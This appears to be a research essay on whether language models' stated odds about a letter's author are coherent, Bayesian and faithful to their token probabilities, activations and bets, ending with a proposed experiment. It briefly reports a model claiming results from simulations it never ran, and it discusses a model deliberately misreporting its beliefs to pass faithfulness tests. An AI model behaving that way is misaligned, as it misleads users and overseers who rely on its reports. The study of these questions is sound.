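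Models from 2024 did even worse. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), they estimated the probability that a professor worked in computer science rather than the humanities. Without a description typical of either field, most of them gave the base rate, 75% or 25%. With a description that suggested computer science, one model answered 78% when three-quarters of the professors were computer scientists and 74% when a quarter were. By Bayes' rule, if the first answer was 78%, the second should have been 28%. The paper gives such pairs for several models and for people, and in every case the answer fell by 3 to 14 points when it should have fallen by 42 to 50.

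The models could therefore use a base rate, but they largely ignored it once they had a vivid description. An unsigned letter vividly describes its author, so a model of that generation would probably still have put the chance that Brandt wrote it near 80% after learning that Brandt wrote only one letter in ten.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 judgements from Llama-3.1-70B about an opponent's hidden cards in poker. They found that this model also severely neglected base rates, in this case how common different hands are. It gave too little weight to the opponent's bets as well, since its judgements were slightly closer to a posterior based on the cards alone than to one that took the bets into account.

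In an authorship version of the base-rate test, using different authors in the two boxes would change the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. If the first box contains letters by Brandt and Ames and the second contains letters by Brandt and Cole, 31% is no longer the right answer. If an author is famous, the model may also depart from the base rate given in the prompt. A researcher could avoid that by using unknown writers and including samples of their work in the prompt.

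### Does evidence move the odds by the right amount?

Researchers can check an update by asking a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then testing whether the posterior follows from the other two. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, did this in several ways, each with four fixed hypotheses. They call the deviation from Bayes' rule the information processing gap. Some ways of having a model take in evidence gave nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb.

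The rules of thumb often gave better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities about the world are wrong, so combining them correctly gives a wrong answer. Suppose a model rates Brandt as eight times as likely as Ames to write "whilst", when Brandt is really only twice as likely. If the two were equally likely to be the author before the word was considered, the model's figure implies an 89% chance that Brandt wrote the text, but the right answer is 67%. A model that ignores its own figure and gives 70% breaks Bayes' rule but makes a better forecast. When a model's probabilities are incoherent, at least one of them is wrong, but the posterior may be the most accurate.

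A researcher can remove this ambiguity by putting the correct prior and likelihoods in the prompt. *From Prompts to Posteriors* does this in a game where a model runs up to six experiments to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. All five models that played without reasoning ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian player did. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior when it was switched on.

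A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but without access to a computer it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, its answers were close to the correct ones.

Larger and more capable models also do better by one measure. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that their actual updates correlated more strongly with the updates required by their own likelihoods. But a correlation misses some errors. For example, if every update were exactly half the right size, the correlation would still be 1.

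Some models update too much and others too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes reasoning models that overreacted to new data, both in what they stated and in what they chose to test next. Bigelow and colleagues had found that a small model's token probabilities changed too little, with each further example of a character's views counting for less than it should.

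Long interactions can make updating worse. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models had to infer what kind of strategy an opponent was using, which resembles judging a speaker's hidden role. In early rounds, the beliefs researchers measured inside the models followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the models' stated beliefs did, but updating got worse as the game went on.

*Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* reports that models also violated the martingale property in three experiments on learning from examples in a prompt. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same idea to the token probabilities of a model's answers, tracking how they drift as the model reads more of its own output. Such drift would be a problem for authorship questions, because a model could become surer that Brandt wrote a text just by rereading its own argument for Brandt, without any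 new evidence.

### Training models to update better

Developers can train a model to update well on new evidence. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes models trained to copy the guesses of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which works out a user's preferences from the user's choices. These models updated better than models trained on the correct answers. The ideal assistant often guesses wrong at first, when it has little evidence, and a model may learn from those mistakes how much one choice can reveal.

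*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tests models trained this way on each property of Bayes' rule separately. In one test, the experimenters shuffled the user's first four choices, and the models' accuracy stayed the same. These experiments are closer to judging authorship than most, because the models infer a stable fact about a person from what the person has done. But a user's choice between a few options is much simpler than a page of prose, and the experimenters could calculate the right update exactly.

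### No posterior, or a noisy report of one?

These failures may mean that the model has no posterior to report. If it gives Brandt 60%, Ames 50% and Cole 30% in separate conversations, the figures add up to 140%, so they can't all come from a single distribution. The model may be making up a plausible figure each time.

The usual reply is that a coherent belief can produce incoherent reports. Psychologists say this about people, and Zhu and Griffiths extend it to language models. In one account, called probability theory plus noise, a person draws examples from a coherent belief but misreads some of them. In another, the Bayesian Sampler, the person draws only a few examples and hedges by mixing them with a general expectation about probabilities. If θ is the underlying belief, N the number of examples and β the strength of a general expectation centred on 50%, the average report is:

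average report = (N × θ + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

With eight examples and β = 1, this becomes 0.8 × θ + 0.1. The table shows the result of applying it to a coherent belief about the letter.

| Candidate | Underlying belief | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | 24% | 29% |
| Brandt | 57% | 56% |
| Cole | 19% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 110% |

The reported probabilities add up to more than 100% even though the underlying belief is coherent. With ten candidates instead of three, they would add up to 180%. This fits Zhu and Griffiths's finding that the total rose with each added term. Both accounts predict this pattern, but Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler for language models because next-word prediction can itself be described as a form of Bayesian inference.

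However, this pattern does not prove that there is a hidden coherent belief. Zhu and Griffiths point out that answering 50% to every question would produce the pattern in its most extreme form. Models do vary their answers, but a vague sense of what is likely, combined with a habit of hedging, could produce much the same pattern.

Both accounts also predict that the probabilities of "Brandt" and "not Brandt" will still add up to 100% on average, because hedging raises one by as much as it lowers the other. The two probabilities Qwen3.8-27B stated added up to 105% on average, close to the prediction. Its two token probabilities added up to only 74%, which this kind of hedging can't explain. The model leaned towards "no" whichever question it was asked.

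Comparing answers across Potash's three wordings helps show how much of the gap between a model's two estimates remains after allowing for random variation. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log odds. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency, but Gemini had a persistent gap of about 0.28. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also had clear persistent gaps, while the estimated persistent gap for Claude Opus 5.5 was zero, with an upper limit of 0.14.

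So random noise could explain nearly all of the incoherence in some models but not in others. A persistent gap doesn't rule out a coherent belief, because consistent hedging towards 50% could produce that gap too. But if the gap persists, a researcher can't recover the belief just by asking again and averaging the answers.

A different objection, made in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), is that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution. Someone may think that Brandt probably wrote the letter and also that Ames probably did, without ever having compared the two thoughts. That person's reports would be honest but would not form a posterior distribution.

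*BASIL* (2025) tests only the stated probabilities and leaves open whether they correspond to anything inside the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) asks instead whether a single inferred degree of belief predicts how a model will respond to new prompts.

The noisy-report reply is most convincing when the errors are small, vary with the wording and centre on a coherent set of numbers. The base-rate failures of 2024 don't fit that pattern. Noisy reports of the right posterior would scatter around 28%, but the model's answers stayed near 74%. If the answer moves by only four points when the prior odds change by a factor of nine, the model has left out a large part of the calculation.

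### Why passing proves little

A model can pass all of these tests without reading the letter. If it always gives Ames, Brandt and Cole a third each, the probabilities add up to one, order makes no difference, and the expected posterior equals the current probability. If someone changes the prior, the model can repeat the new prior. Bayes' rule requires these answers from a reader who learns nothing from the text about who wrote it.

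A model that reasons before answering can also work out a coherent answer on the spot. Suppose it gives Brandt 80% because that sounds about right for a strong resemblance. When the researcher says that Brandt wrote one letter in ten, the model can convert 80% to odds, divide by nine and answer 31%. The two answers are consistent, but the first was arbitrary and the model had no second estimate until it calculated one from the first.

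Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment that Vitali and Banaji (2026) report in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Either before or after these questions, they also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Both models almost always answered that exactly 0% of nurses do, which implies that the person who operated is certainly the doctor.

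Claude gave that person a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions where it had stated the shares first, and a median of 95% where it had not yet stated them. The case was the same, and Claude's view of nurses presumably was too, but its answer was exactly consistent with the shares only when it had already stated them. The order had a similarly large effect on GPT-4o and a smaller one on people.

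This also weakens the good results from *From Prompts to Posteriors*. In a shared conversation, a model that has given Ames 60% has that answer in its context and can work out that only 40% is left. In the protein game, the reasoning models wrote out Bayes' rule and often rechecked the result for thousands of tokens. That shows they can calculate a posterior from given figures, which is useful to anyone who wants good odds, but not that they had a posterior before they calculated it.

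Asking the questions in separate conversations is a stricter test, because the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. But if the prompt states every probability, the model can repeat the same calculation each time. On Potash's questions of this kind, excluding those about claims with several linked parts, the average gap was at most 0.055 in log odds for every model, including those that did badly elsewhere. Coherent answers are harder to calculate when the evidence is only in words and the model has to supply the numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent gap on such questions was still only about 0.11 in log odds, or less than 3 percentage points near even odds, which is better evidence of a stable judgement. Even so, a model that weighs the same clues in the same way every time will give consistent answers, whether or not it had formed a belief before it was asked.

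## Do the stated odds match the model's word probabilities, activations and choices?

The best current models state odds that match their choices fairly well. We mostly don't know whether the stated odds also match the models' word probabilities or activations, because researchers have rarely measured the odds alongside either one on the same question about a writer. The clearest sign of a mismatch comes from an older model whose word probabilities identified authors far better than its answers did.

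### Predicting a text from a sample

A model that has just read one of Brandt's letters should predict another of Brandt's letters a little better. Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, used this to identify authors. They gave a model a sample of one candidate's writing, then the line "Here is the text from the same author:", then the disputed text. The model wrote nothing. The researchers added up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to each token of the disputed text, and repeated this with a sample from every other candidate. If the candidates have equal priors, Bayes' rule turns these totals, L, into a posterior:

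P(writer i | text) = exp(Lᵢ) ÷ (the sum of exp(Lⱼ) over all candidates)

In one illustration, either of two candidates might have written a film review of more than 300 words. The review's total log probability was −958.41 after a writing sample from one candidate and −964.51 after a sample from the other. The difference of 6.10 gives odds of about 446 to 1, although each word was on average only about 2% more probable after the first sample than after the second.

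For the main test, they used ten candidates with one sample each. They also had chat models read all ten samples and name the author. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Method | Film reviews | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base model) | Word probabilities | 85% | 82% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Word probabilities | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Answer to a question | 31% | 22% |
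| GPT-4-Turbo | Answer to a question | 34% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answer to a question | 69% | 47% |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct's word probabilities therefore contained a lot of information about the author that was missing from its answers. But answering the question was also harder, because the model had to compare ten samples in one long prompt, while the calculation used one sample at a time and the researchers made the comparison. GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the stronger GPT-4-Turbo by 35 points on film reviews, so the question format probably caused errors that had little to do with recognising style. The models also gave only a name, so there is no stated probability to compare with the calculated one.

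Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Without the line about the same author, the base model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 85% to 70%. Replacing that line with three longer versions made little difference. Post-training had a larger effect on small models. Llama-3-8B scored 82% on film reviews as a base model and 69% as a chat model, so word probabilities from a chat model may understate what it learned about writers in pre-training.

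Subject matter is another problem, because a sample of Brandt's writing about gardening will make any letter about gardening more probable, whoever wrote it. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from content in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*. They had a model rewrite each text in a neutral style. They then showed a base model the neutral and original versions of Brandt's sample, followed by the neutral version of the disputed letter, and measured how well it predicted the original letter. The neutral letter already supplies most of the content, so Brandt's sample should mainly help the model predict the original's style.

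The researchers tested this on verification, which means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches. Across 11 sets of texts, their best version averaged 74.9%, while two methods that asked a model of the same size for a judgement averaged 57.3% and 30.1%. Some of that advantage came from extra data, because the researchers used 2,000 labelled pairs to set the cut-off for a match and compared each score with scores for other texts from the same collection. Without those comparison texts, the average was 70.3%.

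They needed the comparison texts because some letters are easier to predict than others, regardless of who wrote them. If the question is "Did Brandt write this?", a high score may only mean that the letter is predictable. This isn't a problem when choosing between Ames, Brandt and Cole as the author of the same letter, because its difficulty affects all three scores.

An older approach is to train a separate model for each author. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2, a small early language model, in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, and found that each copy predicted its own author's unseen writing best. Their results supported Ruth Plumly Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, originally credited to L. Frank Baum. This method can identify an author, but it can't show what probability a general-purpose model assigns to that author, because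 each copy was trained on only one writer's work.

### Odds of three million to one

Word probabilities produce extreme odds very quickly. Suppose that a model predicts a 300-token letter better after Brandt's sample than after Ames's, by an average of 0.05 nats per token. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, and 0.05 nats means that each token is about 5% more probable. Over the whole letter:

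300 × 0.05 = 15 nats, and e¹⁵ ≈ 3.3 million

With equal priors, the probability that Brandt wrote the letter would be 99.99997%. A page of prose can rarely justify such certainty, and the number is only as accurate as the model's representation of how each person writes.

Suppose Ames's sample is a formal letter, so the model slightly underestimates how casually Ames writes to friends. If this lowers Ames's log probability by 0.02 nats on every token of a casual 300-token letter, the total error is 6 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of about 400. The errors add up because a misjudged style tends to produce errors in the same direction throughout a letter. Independent errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 0.35 nats (0.02 × √300), or a factor of 1.4.

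Short samples can also make the odds too moderate. Hu and colleagues assume that each sample is enough to identify its author with certainty. Suppose instead that the model learns two styles, one of which makes the letter 100 times as probable as the other. If each sample leaves a 10% chance that its writer has the other style, the ratio that the researchers measure is:

(0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 8

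How the tokens' log-probabilities are combined makes an even larger difference. Miralles-González and colleagues average them over the letter instead of adding them up. This keeps the ranking of the candidates the same, but in the 0.05-nat example, putting the averages into Bayes' rule would give Brandt 51%, while the sums can give near certainty.

A researcher could choose a figure in between by multiplying the 15 nats by a constant. With a constant of 0.1, the log odds would be 1.5 and Brandt's probability 82%. To test whether the model's stated 82% is faithful, the researcher has to derive the constant from the model's own behaviour. Fitting the constant to letters with known authors, so that attributions given a probability of 82% are right about 82% of the time, would improve calibration. It would not test faithfulness, because the scale would come from the known authorship of the letters.

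So it would be unfair to call a stated 80% unfaithful just because the raw calculation gives 99.99997%. A fairer test is whether the model gives higher probabilities for letters where the gap in word probabilities is wider. This test doesn't depend on the constant or require knowing who wrote the letters.

### Reading a writer's attributes from activations

Research on how models internally represent a writer's attributes has mainly studied chatbot users. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers had language models invent thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They then appended an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained linear probes to predict the attribute from Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations at the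 sentence's last token. The probes were right on 94% to 98% of held-out conversations.

A dashboard beside the chat window displayed the model's supposed view of the user, with a confidence from 0% to 100%. This percentage came from the probe, not from the model's statements. It also depended on how common each group was in the invented conversations, which may differ from the model's own prior. Each category had its own separately trained probe, so the percentages for the four age groups need not add up to 100%.

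*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, which counted words and short strings of letters without using a language model, was right 91% to 98% of the time on the same kind of data. The invented users' wording was usually enough to classify them, so a probe could succeed just because the activations preserved those words. The probe's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that Llama's activations represented anything about the user beyond the wording, though they may have.

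Changing the activations gives better evidence. In the dashboard study, the researchers pushed the activations towards one group or another while the model answered 30 questions per attribute. When they used the probes that worked best for this, another model correctly identified the direction of the push from the answers in 93% to 100% of cases. When they pushed towards a low social class, the chatbot answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

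*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the neurons behind each word a model uses to fill in a user's attributes. In the prompts, a user mentions a hobby, such as lifting weights, and asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. The model has to fill in fields such as gender and occupation. This connects activations to an explicit claim about the writer, but the claim is a single word with a token probability, not a stated percentage.

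Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, came closest to comparing a model's activations with its own beliefs. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions about the user after real conversations, and recorded each option's token probability, averaged over several orderings of the options. They used these distributions as the target, not the true facts about the users.

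They then used two copies of each model. The first copy processed the conversation, and a formula compressed its activations at the last token into 128 numbers. The second copy received only a question about the user, and a second formula added those numbers to its activations. The researchers trained both formulas until the second copy gave nearly the same probabilities as a model that had processed the conversation.

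The 128 numbers preserved most of what a probe could learn from the full activations about the model's most likely answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting these numbers towards a chosen attribute changed the model's answer 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a similar shift in the full activations and 13% for a random shift. Shifting the numbers was far from precise, because it also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Changing the user's apparent intent also affected whether a model refused an identically worded request.

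This is good evidence that a model's activations contain information it can use when it assigns probabilities to possible traits of its user. But the model never wrote a percentage, and the probe test counted only the most likely answer, so giving "university graduate" 51% or 95% would count as the same belief.

Holmov and colleagues also showed that probe results can be badly misleading when the training texts contain explicit clues. Probes trained on prompts with an added statement about the user had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at predicting the model's own answers after natural conversations. Most unsigned letters are more like the natural conversations.

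A search found no study that compares what a probe predicts about a writer's identity or attributes from a model's activations with the percentages the same model states. The closest work is on the strategic games described earlier, where researchers compared beliefs about an opponent's strategy measured inside models with the beliefs the models stated.

### Sixteen questions about one hidden role

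If a model says there is a 70% chance that a player in the game Werewolf is a werewolf, it should also vote and bet as though the chance were 70%. Smolin and Wilder tested this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result, and whether a Werewolf player was a werewolf.

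Werewolf is the closest of the three to judging a writer. The model read a transcript of a game between AI players, along with the private information of one player who was not a werewolf. In a published example, that player is a doctor called Alex, and the question is about Jamie. Two of the six other surviving players are werewolves, so the probability that Jamie is a werewolf is one in three before the chat provides any clues.

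For each case, the model answered 16 questions in separate prompts, reasoning in writing before each answer.

| Type of question | Number | Example for Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from 0 to 1 | 1 | How probable is it that Jamie is a werewolf? |
| Likelihood in words, or a range | 2 | Somewhat likely? Between 20% and 40%? |
| Plain decision | 1 | In a final vote, would you eliminate Jamie? |
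| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Eliminate Jamie if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if Jamie is a werewolf, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a werewolf is 4 times as bad as a false accusation |

The last three rows contain the same decision in different forms. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 has an average gain of r × p − (1 − p), where p is the probability that Jamie is a werewolf. This is positive when p is greater than 1 ÷ (r + 1), which is 20% for r = 4. The researchers used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

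They then assumed that each case had a single hidden degree of belief, z, and fitted a simple formula to each decision:

log odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log odds of z

The constant β had to be positive, so a stronger belief could only make "yes" more likely. They estimated the constants from one group of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

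For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two domains and tested it on the third, or left out one of the three forms of the decision. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the weaker models, one number explained much less.

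For the best models, the single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers, measured as improvement over guessing. For example, if the inferred belief ordered 90% of pairs correctly and guessing ordered 50%, a stated probability with 90% of that improvement would order 86% correctly (50 + 0.9 × 40).

The thresholds test whether the numbers are at the right level, which good ordering doesn't guarantee. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions switched from "no" to "yes" close to the instructed probability in all three forms. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to say "yes" under an equivalent stated threshold.

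Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning before it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each one. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. In a further test, a model's answers usually predicted its decisions better when both came after the same line of reasoning.

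"The model's belief that Jamie is a werewolf" may not be a single number, even for one transcript. Suppose a model states 40% after one line of reasoning and 70% after another, and each time bets in line with the figure it stated. A researcher who compared the 40% from one conversation with the bet from the other would wrongly conclude that the model's bets don't match its stated odds. The experiment on reasoning covered only two models, neither of them the strongest, so its result could differ in the strongest models.

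### Bets that contradict the stated odds

Older models did much worse at betting on real forecasting questions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely future events were. They then showed each model a market price and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When the models had to maximise the logarithm of their money, most placed bets that were further from the best bet, given their own confidence, than a bet of zero would have been.

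Most of these models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, which has no likelier side. The forecasting task also requires them to distinguish the likelier outcome from the better-value bet. If a model gives an event 70% and the market price implies 90%, the model should bet against the event, even though by its own estimate the event will probably happen. A model that always backs the likelier outcome will often choose the wrong side, even if its probability estimate is good.

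Large and small disagreements also count equally toward the 79%. A model loses little by betting the wrong way if its probability is 51% and the price implies 50%. But the errors were not just random. Each model chose the same side about 90% of the time under two different instructions about what to maximise, so its bets followed something stable that its stated confidence didn't capture.

In another test, the models could look up the answer to a trivia question instead of answering from memory. They generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and Mistral's stated confidence had almost no connection with its searches. Better-calibrated models weren't clearly more consistent. The average correlation was 0.17, but with only seven models, this is weak evidence either way.

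These results conflict less with those from Werewolf than they seem to. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best possible one, while Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to each model's habits. Suppose a model accepts a bet that pays 2 to 1 only when it is at least 60% sure, although 33.3% would be enough. It would often turn down bets that its own belief favours, so it would do badly by Pal and colleagues' standard, but the fitted formula could still predict its choices perfectly from its beliefs. The newest models in the Werewolf experiment are also far stronger, and their thresholds were close to the right ones.

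In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues set out conditions that a model's stated beliefs must meet to explain its decisions. The conditions assume nothing about how the model values the outcomes. Higher stated probabilities should move decisions in a consistent direction. The stated probability should also contain all the information about the truth that affects the decision. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that Brandt wrote each of 100 letters and, in a separate conversation, files 50 of them under Brandt. If Brandt wrote 38 of those 50 but only 22 of the other 50, the filing decisions contain information about the author that the stated 60% leaves out.

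The test covered four medical diagnosis tasks, with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of task and model setting, the diagnosis contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability did not. The amount was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. As the stated probability changed, decisions clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly violated the rule in one.

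Random variation could also produce this result, so the result doesn't prove that the models knew more than they stated. If a model's stated probability and its diagnosis both imperfectly reflect one underlying belief, each will contain some information that the other lacks, just as two readings from an unreliable thermometer are more informative than one. Separate lines of reasoning can lead to quite different probabilities, so some of the extra information probably arose this way.

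A capable model could also pass both tests by deliberately misreporting its beliefs and choosing actions that fit the false reports. Yamin and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a model that passes is indistinguishable from that of some approximately rational agent who holds the stated beliefs, but not that the model itself holds them.

### Why choices and continuations can differ

Even a perfect match between stated odds and choices wouldn't show that the same odds shape the model's next words when it continues a letter. The Assistant states probabilities, casts votes and accepts bets when asked about another person's text. In the Werewolf experiment, the model also reasoned in writing before every answer, so its consistency doesn't show that it held any belief about Jamie while it was only reading the transcript.

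Suppose a model states 24% for Ames, 57% for Brandt and 19% for Cole, and will pay up to 57 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Brandt wrote the letter. Its stated odds match its choices but not its word probabilities. In the earlier example, these odds would give the word "whilst" a probability of 58%. But when the model continues the letter, it gives "whilst" a probability of 75%, which would fit weights of 5%, 90% and 5%.

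The 75% might come from repetition in the letter rather than a belief about the writer. If the letter has already used "whilst" three times, a model can predict the word again just by continuing the pattern. It would then write like Brandt without having compared Brandt with other possible writers.

Sometimes a model's predictions of the next words reveal very little about what it believes. In the game Werewolf, a werewolf who wants to survive writes much the same messages as an innocent player. A model that is 90% sure Jamie is a werewolf could therefore predict almost the same next message as it would for a villager, even though that belief would strongly affect its vote.

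There is some reason to expect that a model's stated odds and its other outputs have a common source. When Holmov and colleagues changed the 128 numbers that determined a model's answers about its user, its stories and film recommendations also changed. But the researchers illustrated this with a few examples, all of them replies to the user. They did not test whether the model would continue the user's own message differently.

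### One experiment with the same letters

To settle the question, researchers would have to take all four measurements on the same texts and candidate authors. A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no experiment that does this. Hu and colleagues compared word probabilities with named authors, Holmov and colleagues compared activations with multiple-choice answers, and Smolin and Wilder compared stated odds with choices.

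Such an experiment could use 60 volunteers who have published nothing, in 20 groups of three who write about similar subjects. Each volunteer would supply seven private letters, two as samples and five for testing, which makes 300 test letters. In every prompt, researchers would include the samples from all three candidates and tell the model that each candidate is equally likely to have written the test letter. The model would have to be open, because researchers need its token probabilities and activations.

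| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Stated odds | Ask for three probabilities that add up to one, with the names in every order |
| Probability of the letter | Label the letter with each name in turn and measure how well the model predicts it |
| Continuation weights | Find the mix of the three labelled continuations that best matches the unlabelled one |
| Activations | Train a probe to predict the continuation weights, and test it on other groups of writers |
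| Choices | Offer bets on each candidate at several prices |

To find the continuation weights, the researchers would record the model's probabilities for many possible next words after each letter, once with no name on the letter and once with each of the three candidates' names. They would then choose the weights so that the weighted average of the three named predictions matches the unnamed prediction as closely as possible across all the words.

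One word isn't enough to determine the weights, because weights of 24%, 57% and 19% for Ames, Brandt and Cole give "whilst" the same 58% probability as weights of 32%, 68% and 0%. Suppose the next word could instead be "shall" or "will", and that Ames writes "shall" 60% of the time, Brandt 30% and Cole 10%. The first set of weights gives "shall" a probability of 33% and the second gives it 40%, so using both words distinguishes the two sets. If no weights fit the model's word probabilities well, the model is probably copying patterns from the letter or predicting a writer who isn't on the list.

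These weights would also solve the problem of the missing constant. If a model followed Bayes' rule exactly, the odds calculated from the probability of the whole letter would equal the continuation weights without any adjustment. If the calculation gives 15 nats in favour of Brandt and the continuation weights correspond to 1.5, the model treats the evidence as a tenth as strong as its word probabilities imply. The researchers could measure this without revealing who wrote any letter.

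Agreement between the stated odds, bets and continuations would not show that they have a common source, because all three will favour Brandt if a letter is obviously by Brandt. The researchers could check for this with a second model that is about as accurate. If the first model's stated odds reflect its own state, they should match its own continuation weights better than the second model's, especially on letters where the two models disagree.

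Researchers would also have to repeat each measurement to learn how much it varies by chance, and run the experiment both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the model would write one analysis of the letter, and every measurement would follow that analysis. Otherwise, the model could reach different conclusions in two conversations, and the difference could look like an unfaithful report.

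Finally, the researchers could replace the model's activations at the end of one letter with those from another letter in the same group whose continuation weights favour a different candidate. If the stated odds, the bets and the continuation all moved towards that candidate by similar amounts, they would probably depend on the same internal belief. If only the odds and the bets moved, the model would have a belief that it uses to answer questions about the writer but not to predict what the writer will say next.
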